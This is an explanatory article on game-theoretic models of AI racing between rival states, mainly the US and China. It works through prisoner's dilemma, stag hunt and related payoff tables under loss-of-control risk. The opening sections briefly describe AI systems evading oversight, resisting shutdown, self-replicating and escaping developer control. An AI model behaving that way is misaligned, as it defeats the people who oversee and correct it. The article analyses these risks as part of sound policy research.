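# The game theory of AI loss-of-control risk between rival states

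## The rivalry, the danger and the games used to describe them

Two states that compete to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) face two dangers. The rival may pull ahead and exploit its lead, or a system may escape its developer's control, which could harm both countries. A government has reason to hurry if it worries mainly about falling behind, and to slow down if it worries mainly about losing control. How much slowing down helps depends on what the other government does. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, is the usual tool for such problems. Scholars of international politics have applied it to conflict between states since the 1950s, and a smaller group of researchers has applied it to AI since the mid-2010s.

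### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its developers cannot correct or stop, with catastrophic results. The wording varies by author. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, adds that regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) includes both systems actively undermining human supervision and people passively giving control away.

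Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared a range of definitions of loss of control, including one from a US Senate bill and one from a statement that experts signed in Shanghai, and found no consensus. The definitions differ on how capable the system must be and whether anyone could recover control afterwards. Stix and colleagues prefer to grade events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" does some harm and people contain it fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still end it, though this may take great effort and expense. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the main example. The grade affects the games because a government will presumably give up more to avoid extinction than to avoid a very damaging accident that people can end.

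The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three preconditions for loss of control. The system must be able to evade oversight and defeat attempts to rein it in. It must also tend to use that ability, for instance because training gave it a goal its developers did not intend. And people must deploy it where it can do harm, with access to power grids or cloud computing, for example. Rivalry affects deployment most directly, because anyone under competitive pressure is tempted to skimp on safeguards that take money or time.

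Experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. Some find extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In July 2026, Casper and colleagues judged that existing systems were not yet capable enough for a loss of control, although tests had produced early evidence of some of its components, including resistance to shutdown and self-replication.

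Both rivals can fear losing control of an AI system because there is no obvious barrier to keep a system that can copy itself onto new servers within the country that built it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, assumes that if hurried development in either country produces a dangerous system, both countries suffer the same harm. This is a strong assumption, because damage from a limited event could fall mostly on the country where it began.

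The usual example of such a rivalry is the United States and China. Most of the leading AI developers work in one of the two countries, and both governments treat AI as a matter of national strategy. Abraham and colleagues recount that successive American administrations have used export controls and investment restrictions to keep critical technology from competitors, that the White House's AI action plan of July 2025 stressed national leadership, and that China has launched similar initiatives.

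There is some evidence that specialists on both sides see the danger similarly. Contributors to the text by Casper and colleagues came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. They agreed that research on managing AI's risks is often an area of mutual interest for competitors. But most of them were scientists and company staff with no power to commit a government, and agreeing on what to study means giving up far less than agreeing to slow down.

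### How to read a payoff table

In the simplest games, each state can either race, which means developing AI as fast as possible and accepting more danger, or hold back. Researchers also call these choices "accelerate" and "baseline", "build" and "pause", or "defect" and "cooperate". With two states, there are four possible outcomes, and a payoff table shows how good each one is for each state. In the table below, 4 marks a state's favourite outcome and 1 its least favourite. The first number in each pair is for State A and the second is for State B.

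| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the table, if State B holds back, State A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. A state's best reply is the choice that gets it the most, given what its rival does, so racing is A's best reply in both cases. A choice that is the best reply whatever the rival does is called a dominant strategy. B faces the same numbers, so racing is dominant for B too, and both race and each gets 2.

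A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. This table has one, in which both states race. A state that switched to holding back would drop from 2 to 1. Joint restraint is better for both but is not an equilibrium, since either state could go from 3 to 4 by racing. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium, provided the players may choose at random, though not that the equilibrium is good for any of them. Zagare and Slantchev's *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches* notes that scholars found it paradoxical that two irrational players could do better than two rational ones.

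For either state, R (reward) is the payoff when both hold back, T (temptation) when it races alone, S (sucker's payoff) when it holds back alone, and P (punishment) when both race. In the table, T is 4, R is 3, P is 2 and S is 1. The order of these payoffs determines which game the two states are in. Their sizes matter for further questions, such as how sure a state needs to be that its rival will hold back in order to do the same.

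### Five games

The table above is a prisoner's dilemma, with T > R > P > S. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at RAND, devised the game in 1950. Albert Tucker, a Princeton mathematician, named it and made up the story to explain it to psychology students. In the version in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985), the authorities suspect two prisoners of a major crime but can prove only a minor one. If both keep quiet, both get a light sentence. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both inform, both get a moderate sentence. Each prisoner does better by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet.

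The stag hunt comes from a parable by Rousseau. Hunters have surrounded a stag and will catch it only if everyone stays in place. If one hunter leaves to chase a passing rabbit, he gets a small meal, the stag escapes, and the others eat nothing. If everyone chases rabbits, each has some chance of a small meal. Every hunter likes the stag best, so R > T and R > P, but none wants to be the only one still waiting for it, so P > S. The game has two equilibria, one in which everyone stays and one in which everyone leaves, and a hunter's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. It is also called the assurance game or the trust dilemma.

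*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) used both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma to model arms competition, and much of the later vocabulary comes from that article. In its stag hunt, the hunters may fail to cooperate even though they all want the same thing. One may not understand the situation, lose control at the sight of a rabbit, or suspect that another is unreliable. Voicing that suspicion gives the others more reason to leave first.

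In chicken, T > R > S > P. Two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road. If only one swerves, he is the chicken and the other is the hero. If both swerve, neither loses much face, and if neither does, they crash. Each driver wants to go straight if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other will go straight. Leaving aside random choices, the game again has two equilibria, but in each one driver wins and the other gives way. Zagare and Slantchev cite 1971 work by the political scientist Glenn Snyder for chicken's prominence in the study of conflict between states, where it became a common way to picture nuclear deterrence.

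The two remaining games are Harmony and Deadlock. Harmony has R > T and S > P, so a state prefers restraint regardless of what its rival does. Oye gives the example of free traders who think open markets are best for their own country even when other countries close theirs. Deadlock has T > P > R > S, so each side prefers a joint race to joint restraint. Oye observes that conflict was inevitable if the United States and the Soviet Union both preferred an arms race to arms control.

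### Two questions that separate the games

If a state is always better off when its rival holds back (R > S and T > P), two comparisons are enough to tell these games apart, without checking each ordering in full. This assumption is reasonable where a racing rival both gains ground and adds to the danger. Comparing T with R shows whether a state would race if its rival held back, and comparing P with S shows whether it would race if its rival raced.

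| Game | Race if the rival holds back? | Race if the rival races? | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes (T > R) | Yes (P > S) | Both race |
| Stag hunt | No (R > T) | Yes (P > S) | Both hold back, or both race |
| Chicken | Yes (T > R) | No (S > P) | One races and the other holds back |
| Harmony | No (R > T) | No (S > P) | Both hold back |
| Deadlock | Yes (T > R) | Yes (P > S) | Both race |

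In both deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. The games differ only in how P, the payoff to each state when both race, compares with R, the payoff when both hold back. P is higher in deadlock, so both states prefer the joint race to mutual restraint, while R is higher in a prisoner's dilemma, so racing leaves both worse off than if they had held back.

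A state that would race even if its rival held back is seeking an advantage, while a state that would race only if its rival did is protecting itself. Jervis drew the same distinction, noting that players have both offensive and defensive reasons to defect in the prisoner's dilemma but only defensive ones in the stag hunt.

This matters for the common argument that if we do not build AI, they will. The argument relies on P > S, which may well be true. But P > S holds in both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, so the argument cannot show that joint restraint would fail. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum that omits the same possibility. It discussed whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, before Russia did. The memorandum compared the cases in which Britain alone built, Russia alone built, and both built, but left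 out the case in which neither did. On that comparison, Britain should build.

All four payoffs are also judgements, and officials who share the same facts can disagree about them. Americans disagreed about S when they argued over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe almost certain. Experts are far apart on the risk of losing control of AI, so there is at least as much room for disagreement, and two governments could easily believe they are in different games.

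### Why the label matters

Each game calls for a different remedy. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back is unreliable without enforcement, since each side gains by breaking it. Within a country, the government can enforce cooperation. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* gives the example of national defence, which the state funds through taxes because people would not pay for it voluntarily. No authority can enforce an agreement between the United States and China, so each would have to detect and punish the other's violations.

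In a stag hunt, each state needs assurance that the other is holding back, and once it has that, it has no wish to cheat. Inspections would still be valuable, but penalties would matter much less. In chicken, the states bargain over who yields, and each gains by convincing the other that it will not. Cold War theorists drew some alarming advice from this, such as feigning irrationality or deliberately giving up control over events. States in harmony need no agreement, and states in deadlock cannot reach one unless the payoffs change first.

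States' behaviour is a poor guide to which game they are playing. Oye passes on a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that an observer who sees conflict should suspect deadlock before looking for a more intricate explanation, and one who sees cooperation should suspect harmony. The same caution applies to AI, because we would expect two states to race each other in a prisoner's dilemma, in a deadlock, and in a stag hunt where neither trusts the other.

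The disputed claim is that shared danger changes the game. If a state that races would also suffer from a loss of control, racing alone is worth less to it. If the danger is large enough, the payoff from racing alone (T) falls below the payoff from mutual restraint (R), and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt or a game in which cooperation is easier still.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) defend a version of this for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, and so does the essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. Abraham and colleagues find that either kind of game can result, depending on whether the advantage of being first outweighs the shared harm. The essay also quotes an opponent, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called hopes for a safety treaty fanciful because governments that took the danger seriously would also see that a lag of a few months might leave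 them behind for good. His objection is serious because a belief that the systems will be extremely powerful raises both the value of winning and the expected harm from an accident, so that belief alone does not push T below R.

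## One shared risk: from prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt

In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, a philosophy teacher who writes as Ikaxas worked out how large a shared danger must be to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The essay answers an argument by Hunter Ash, who is sceptical of AI safety concerns. Ash observes that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, so each nuclear power can wait and threaten to retaliate. Ash argues that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most tasks, would be the same act as using it, so a state that held back would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival cheated. Ash concludes that restraint could work only if the chance of catastrophe were well above 50%.

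Ikaxas replies that nuclear deterrence is itself a stag hunt and illustrates this with payoffs. If neither side strikes, each gets 0. A side that strikes alone gets −2, because the victim can still hit back, so neither wants to strike a rival that refrains. If both strike, each gets −4, and a side that is struck while refraining gets −5. In the AI race, the risk of an accident can deter a state as retaliation does, because a state that races alone may lose control of its own system.

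### How large the danger must be

Let G be what a state gains by winning the race with a system it controls, and F what it loses if its rival does so. D is each state's loss if the winner's system escapes control, and p is the chance that this happens. If neither state builds, nothing changes, so R is 0. A state that races alone is sure to win, and if both race, each has an even chance. Ikaxas also assumes that the first superintelligence could defeat any later one or prevent its creation, so only the winner's system matters. The payoffs are then:

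- R = 0
- T = (1 − p)G − pD
- S = −(1 − p)F − pD
- P = (1 − p)(G − F)/2 − pD

Each of the last three combines two possibilities. A state that races alone keeps control with probability 1 − p and gains G, or loses control with probability p and suffers D. The other two cases have the same probability p of suffering D, but different payoffs if control is kept. A state that holds back alone then loses F. When both race, each state is equally likely to gain G or lose F, so its expected payoff if control is kept is (G − F)/2.

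A state is tempted to race alone if T is greater than R, which here means that (1 − p)G is greater than pD. The two are equal when

p = G/(G + D).

Above this value of p, the game is a stag hunt. If D is nine times G, the crossover comes at 10%. If D is 99 times G, it comes at 1%. Suppose that G and F are both 10 and D is 90:

| Payoff | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Racing alone (T) | 5 | −10 |
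| Both hold back (R) | 0 | 0 |
| Both race (P) | −4.5 | −18 |
| Holding back alone (S) | −14 | −26 |

At 5% the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and at 20% it is a stag hunt.

F does not appear in the crossover formula because it measures how bad it is for a state if its rival wins, and a state deciding whether to race against a rival that is holding back does not face that outcome. In this model, then, a government cannot show that it is in a prisoner's dilemma by pointing out how terrible it would be to lose. F does affect how risky it is to trust a rival. If F rises from 10 to 100 in the 20% case, the game remains a stag hunt, but a state that wrongly trusts its rival does 44 points worse than if it had raced, rather than 8. It would therefore want to be much surer of its rival before holding back.

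F also determines whether the game can be a deadlock, in which both states prefer a joint race to joint restraint. If losing is less bad than winning is good, an even chance of winning is worth having on average, and both states may prefer to race. They do when P is greater than 0, which is the same as p being below (G − F)/(G − F + 2D). With G at 10, F at 4 and D at 90, the game is a deadlock below about 3%, a prisoner's dilemma from there to 10%, and a stag hunt above 10%. A government might put F that low if it thought a rival's victory would leave most of what it valued intact. If F is at least as large as G, there is no deadlock at any level of danger.

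The formula also assumes that both governments hold the same view of the danger. Suppose that, with G and F at 10 and D at 90, one government puts p at 5% and the other at 20%. The less worried government races whatever its rival does. The more worried one would hold back if its rival did, but it can see that its rival won't, so it races too. An agreement that needs no enforcement therefore requires both governments to be above the crossover, and each to know that the other is. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In a stag hunt, restraint is rational only for a state that expects the other to hold back too.

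Ikaxas thinks that many of the people running the leading Western AI companies are already above the crossover, but their public estimates are weaker evidence for this than they look. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is not zero, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is probably not negligible. With D at nine times G, a 10% estimate is exactly at the crossover, and "not zero" could be on either side of it. Company heads also do not decide what governments do, and a general estimate of the chance of disaster may differ from p, the chance that the winner of a race loses control.

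### When holding back means going slower

In the LessWrong model, two states that hold back do not build the technology at all. In a RAND study, Abraham and colleagues consider milder restraint. Exactly one of their two countries is certain to develop AGI. Without knowing the other's choice, each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk.

The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives B, which it earns by adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x of being first, where x is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. This covers more than loss of control, since Abraham and colleagues also include misuse of the technology to make weapons and instability between great powers. The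 payoffs are:

- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c
- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c

Subtracting R from T leaves (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, and being first rather than second is worth A − B, so their product is the expected benefit of accelerating alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this benefit exceeds c, and what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game if it is less than c. R is always greater than P here, because two countries that both accelerate each lose c without improving their chances of being first, so this coordination game is a stag hunt.

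Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%, and those 25 percentage points are worth a quarter of 80, or 20. The game therefore changes when c passes 20:

| Payoff | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Racing alone (T) | 70 | 50 |
| Both hold back (R) | 60 | 60 |
| Both race (P) | 50 | 30 |
| Holding back alone (S) | 30 | 10 |
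| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

Factors other than the danger can also change the game. If acceleration helps less than the countries had thought, so that x is 0.4, breaking ranks is worth only 8, and even a loss of 10 from the danger is enough to make the game a stag hunt. Raising B from 20 to 70 has a similar effect, because it narrows the gap between first and second place to 30 and cuts the benefit of breaking ranks to 7.5. A credible promise to share the technology could therefore partly replace fear of an accident as a reason not to break ranks.

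The penalty for losing affects the crossover here, unlike in the LessWrong model. Two countries that both go slowly are still racing, and one will come second. Accelerating makes a country less likely to be second, so the worse second place is, the stronger the temptation to accelerate. Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive, but the arithmetic also works if it is negative. If second place means domination by the rival and B is −100, accelerating is worth 50. The cost of 30 that produced a stag hunt in the table then produces a prisoner's dilemma. Governments that fear falling behind therefore have more reason to doubt an agreement to slow down than an agreement to stop, if they can be confident that the rival has stopped.

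Governments could also try to lower T deliberately. Abraham and colleagues describe earlier proposals for a global AI consortium, which would give its members real-time access to the most advanced models and penalise members that broke the rules. In the example with c at 10, racing alone beats joint restraint by 10 points. A larger penalty, including what a country would lose by being shut out, would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without anyone becoming more afraid of AI. But the members would have to detect violations and agree to punish them, which is harder when one of the members is a great power.

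### When the prize and the danger grow together

Both models treat the sizes of the prize and the danger as separate numbers. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that they are linked. They begin with two assumptions that they attribute to people who want the United States to race: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed, rational and concerned above all with their own survival. They do not defend these assumptions, but they argue that anyone who accepts them should also accept that a race would be extremely dangerous.

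If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up, or intervene when they saw they were about to lose. A decisive advantage therefore requires a sudden leap in ability, large enough to undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman think a state attempting such a leap would face three dangers.

One is war. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, or to steal the research. The racing state could avoid this if its rival did not understand the stakes, but then the rival would not be racing. It could try to keep the project secret, but that is unlikely to work with something so large. Or the rival might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither state had time to spare for safety.

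Another danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its own developer if it escaped. The harm would be as large as possible, and Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control would also become more likely. Methods that controlled one generation of systems might fail on a far more capable one, and researchers would have very little time to find new ones. Competition would also draw people and money away from that research. Katzke and Futerman don't say how likely loss of control is overall, only that these assumptions make it more likely.

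The last danger remains even if the system stays under control. Whoever controlled it, perhaps one company or one part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over everyone else in the country. A coup would become much easier, so a state that had raced to protect its democracy might lose it.

From all this, Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, and print the following payoffs:

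| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

By the usual convention, the first number in each cell belongs to the player who chooses the row. On that reading, a state that cooperates while its rival defects gets 2, more than the 1 it would get by also defecting. Cooperation is then best whatever the rival does, and the game is a harmony game. The table is a trust dilemma only if the first number belongs to the player who chooses the column, which gives R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. Katzke and Futerman's text makes clear that they mean a trust dilemma.

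Their argument is strongest against people who want to race purely for defence. A state that cares only about survival gains nothing by overtaking a rival that has truly stopped, so G and the crossover are both close to zero. Almost any danger then makes holding back together better than racing alone. For a state that wants dominance for its own sake, a decisive advantage makes G larger as well as p and D, and the argument doesn't show that the danger must grow faster than the prize. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". That aim could be defensive, but a rival would find it hard to be sure.

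Even a purely defensive state might race if it did not trust its rival. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control. It sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not, and it considers Chinese military dominance as bad as an uncontrolled system. It builds, because 10% is the smaller risk. The result would reverse if inspections or other evidence lowered its estimate for China below 10%. The physicist Arthur Compton would not have considered the two outcomes equally bad. Recalling the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, he said it would be better to live under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

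Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also reject the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and they doubt that racing is in a state's own interest. They argue that racing adds to several risks, that its benefits may be smaller than its supporters think, and that it makes rivals more likely to race. If the risks are greater and the benefits smaller, T is lower. A game that both states play once and simultaneously leaves out the effect on rivals, but that effect could matter a great deal in practice. If a state starts racing to get T and its rival follows, the state ends up with P, which in a prisoner's dilemma is worse than the R it gave up.

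### Why neither model produces chicken

Chicken and Harmony both require S to be greater than P. In the LessWrong model, P − S equals (1 − p)(G + F)/2, which is positive unless control is certain to fail (p = 1). In the RAND model, P − S equals (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is positive as long as accelerating helps a country come first and coming first is better than coming second. Under these conditions, neither model can produce Chicken or Harmony.

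Neither expression contains a separate term for the harm, D or c, because it is the same in P and S and cancels out. Once its rival is racing, a state that holds back faces the same danger as if it raced, and it also gives up its chance of winning. In the LessWrong model, the danger is the same because a single system determines the outcome and is equally likely to escape control whichever state builds it. In the RAND model, the danger is the same because both countries suffer the full harm c as soon as one accelerates, and the harm does not increase if the other accelerates too.

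Abraham and colleagues mention two unusual ways chicken could arise. Both require the slower country to be more likely to come first. In addition, either second place must be worth more than first, or accelerating must bring a benefit instead of a cost. They consider these conditions unrealistic for AGI. With their own payoffs, though, chicken requires a negative c, so the version in which second place is worth more does not produce it. If x is 0.75, A is 20, B is 100 and c is 10, the payoffs T, R, P and S are 70, 60, 50 and 30, which is the same prisoner's dilemma as before.

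They also acknowledge that the game could change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. In the earlier example, one racer brings a cost of 10. If a second racer doubles the cost to 20, P falls from 50 to 40, which is still above the 30 that a country gets by holding back alone. If the cost with two racers is 35, P is 25 and the game becomes chicken. The game changes only if the second racer adds more to the cost than the country gains by staying in the race, which is 20 here.

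A second racer probably adds to the risk of losing control of AI. If competition leads developers to neglect safety, as Katzke and Futerman believe, a state that dropped out would give its rival time to be more careful. They can still rank holding back alone as the worst outcome, because a state that cares only about survival regards a rival's controlled superintelligence as no better than an uncontrolled one. A government that thought it could live with a rival's victory would have more reason to hold back.

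### If leaders want victory as much as they fear ruin

The low crossovers of 10% and 1% depend on D being many times larger than G. Ikaxas considers a ratio of nine conservative, since losing control of a superintelligence would mean losing control of the future and probably extinction. But the ratio depends on what leaders want, so measurements of AI systems cannot settle it. If leaders value victory as much as they fear ruin, the crossover is 50%. If they value victory twice as much as they fear ruin, it is 67%. Ash's claim that the danger would have to be well above 50% is therefore consistent with the formula if leaders value victory more than they fear ruin.

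A commenter on the essay suggested that they might. Extinction ends everything, but victory could mean shaping the whole future according to one's own values, which on some views is worth even more. The commenter doubted that politicians think in those terms, but noted that an ageing leader could have a more personal motive, since getting superintelligence soon could let them live almost indefinitely. Ikaxas answered that most officials do not have life extension in mind when making these decisions, though the heads of AI companies might. The commenter replied that officials will start thinking about it at about the time they start taking extinction seriously, because both follow from taking superintelligence seriously.

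The commenter's reply is hard to dismiss, and it also casts doubt on the assumption that the states lose nothing by both holding back. A leader who expects to die while waiting would give R a negative value. With G at 10 and D at 90, an R of −5 raises the crossover from 10% to 15%. Such a leader would lose less from a short pause than from an indefinite one, so the length of an agreement could affect which game the two states are in.

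Even a leader who wants victory as much as they fear ruin might accept a slowdown when the danger is well below 50%. In the RAND model, a country that keeps to the baseline pace alongside its rival still has an even chance of coming first. Suppose that c is the chance p of a disaster multiplied by its harm D, and that D equals the difference in value between first and second place. The crossover is then 0.5 − x. If accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%, a danger above 25% is enough to make the game a stag hunt. If it raises the chance only to 60%, a danger above 10% is enough. The threshold approaches 50% only if accelerating alone makes victory almost certain.

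## Danger from one's own systems, the rival's, or both

In both the LessWrong model and the RAND model, a state gains no safety by holding back while its rival races, because two racing states are no more dangerous than one. A government might instead think that only its rival's systems are dangerous, that an accident abroad would cause harm only there, or that two reckless programmes are much worse than one. These beliefs lead to different games, even between governments that agree on how dangerous AI is overall.

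A simple table is enough to compare them. If both states hold back, each gets 0, so R = 0. A state that races alone gains G, but its system escapes control with probability p and then costs it D, so T = G − pD. A state that holds back alone loses F. If both race, neither gets ahead, so their advantages cancel and only the danger is left. This is an illustration, not an estimate. It assumes that the dangerous systems are all equally likely to escape, that they do so independently of each other, and that gains and losses simply add up. Only the source and the reach of the danger change from row to row:

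| Which systems are dangerous, and to whom | T | S | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each system harms only its builder | G − pD | −F | −pD |
| Either system can ruin both states | G − pD | −F − pD | −(2p − p²)D |
| Only the rival's system is dangerous, and it can ruin both | G | −F − pD | −pD |
| Only the first system matters, and it can ruin both | G − pD | −F − pD | −pD |

With G at 10, F at 20 and D at 100, the games are:

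| p | Harms only its builder | Either can ruin both | Only the rival's is dangerous | Only the first matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% | Stag hunt | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
| 50% | Harmony | Harmony | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
| 90% | Harmony | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

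A state that accepts that its own system is dangerous no longer has an incentive to race alone once pD exceeds G, which here happens when p passes 10%. Above that level, the game depends on how much a state would increase its own danger by joining a race its rival has already started.

### Damage that stays with the builder

If an escaped system would wreck only the country that built it, a state that joins the race takes on an expected loss of pD that it could have avoided entirely, and it avoids losing F. Joining is worthwhile only if pD is less than F, which here means a p below 20%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma up to 10%, a stag hunt from 10% to 20%, and harmony above that. If F were smaller than G, the game between the two thresholds would be chicken instead. At 90%, a state that holds back and leaves its rival to take the risk loses 20, while one that joins can expect to lose 90.

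Few people expect a serious loss of control to stop at a border. Damage that crosses borders does not change either state's best reply if the total harm from two accidents is the sum of the harm from each, because the rival's accidents then harm a state equally whether it races or not.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) analyzes a game of this kind. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better successor, which then does the same. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage of r to each player, so if both start, each suffers 2r. When r is 0.75, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both start and each ends up with −0.5. When r is 1.5, starting harms a player more than it benefits them, whatever the other does, so neither starts. When r is 0.25, the game is a deadlock, in which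 both start and both are better off.

Assuming that the harms from both states' systems add up is reasonable for events that Stix and colleagues call bounded, which people can end and which could happen more than once. The assumption cannot hold for extinction, because it can happen only once.

### When either system can ruin both

If each of two systems independently escapes with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 2p − p². A state that stays out of the race still faces a danger of p from its rival's system. Joining adds only p − p², or p(1 − p), the chance that its own system escapes and its rival's does not.

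| Payoff | p = 5% | p = 15% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing alone (T) | 5 | −5 | −40 | −80 |
| Both hold back (R) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race (P) | −9.75 | −27.75 | −75 | −99 |
| Holding back alone (S) | −25 | −35 | −70 | −110 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Harmony | Stag hunt |

Suppose the rival is racing and each racing state has a 15% chance of ruining both countries. Joining the race adds 12.75 to a state's expected loss from disaster but avoids the loss of 20 from falling behind, so the state joins. At 50%, the added danger is 25 and the state does better to stay out. At 90%, the added danger falls to 9, because the rival will probably ruin both countries anyway and staying out reduces the risk very little, so the state joins again. The game is harmony only between about 28% and 72%.

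Joining also adds p(1 − p)D to the rival's expected losses, which a self-interested state ignores. When p is 15%, joining raises a state's own payoff by 7.25 and lowers its rival's by 22.75. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing AI companies on the same assumption, that a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all of them have at stake. Gan calls the neglected harm to rivals the hazard externality.

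The term p(1 − p) predates the debate about AI. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) derived it for airlines deciding whether to pay for baggage screening. Screening protects an airline from bombs in the bags it loads itself, but not from bombs in bags that other airlines pass on to it. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988, for example, was first loaded onto another airline's flight from Malta. Suppose that screening costs 20, a bomb does 100 of damage, and an unscreened airline has a 25% chance of loading one that destroys its own plane and the same chance of passing one to its partner. If the partner screens, screening removes an expected loss of 25 and is worth the price. If the partner doesn't, screening removes only 18.75, because the plane might be lost anyway, and is not worth the price. It is therefore an equilibrium for both airlines to screen, and also for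 neither to screen. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) found that identical firms have the same two equilibria, with everyone protecting or no one protecting, over a wide range of costs and risks.

AI is closer to Heal and Kunreuther's example of a computer network, where a virus that gets into one machine can damage all the others, than to their airline example, where a bomb can destroy only one plane.

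The airline comparison also shows a weakness in the 90% result. An airline pays for screening whether or not a bomb goes off. A state that has fallen behind may not lose F in the same way, because if its rival's system ruins both countries, it hardly matters who was ahead. *Against racing to AGI* makes the related point that some AI risks may rise as others fall, since learning that AI is unlikely to take over could make it more likely that people will misuse it. If a system obeys its owner, the owner can use it against a rival.

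Suppose a state loses F only if its rival keeps control, as in the LessWrong model. S becomes −(1 − p)F − pD. Joining the race now avoids an expected loss of (1 − p)F but adds one of p(1 − p)D, so racing is worse whenever pD exceeds F. That is the same test as when damage stays with the builder, and the game is harmony at every p above 20%. At 90%, holding back alone gives −92 and joining the race gives −99. The LessWrong author made much the same point in a comment. If a loser's misaligned system could also cause doom, the game could be harmony at every p above a threshold that depends on how likely the loser's system is to do so.

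The game therefore becomes a stag hunt again at 90% only if a state loses F even when ruin follows. That could happen if the state spent years under its rival's domination before the disaster, but it is harder to believe if the disaster comes as soon as the rival's system is finished. On either assumption, the state's two choices differ by only about 10 points, and it expects to lose more than 90 whichever it makes.

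The size of F compared with D matters more. If a state loses F whether or not its rival keeps control, and F is more than a quarter of D, there is no harmony at any level of danger, because p(1 − p) is never more than a quarter. With F at 30 instead of 20, the game is a stag hunt at every level of danger from 10% up. If a state loses F only when its rival keeps control, harmony is possible whenever F is smaller than D. Under either assumption, a government that considers defeat as bad as ruin, like the United States in Katzke and Futerman's example, would never hold back alone.

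*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report on chips that could verify compliance with AI agreements, also begins by treating defeat as equal to catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that this is probably unrealistic, because states would likely rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. They expect a milder view of defeat to make breaking an agreement more tempting, whereas in the table a smaller F makes holding back easier. The results differ because Aarne and Petrie attach the chance of catastrophe to the race as a whole and assume that once one side defects, the other does too. In their model, a state can lose only a race it has joined, so a milder defeat makes racing less frightening. Neither state ever has to decide whether to stay out while the other races, so the danger added by a second racer doesn't affect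 its decision.

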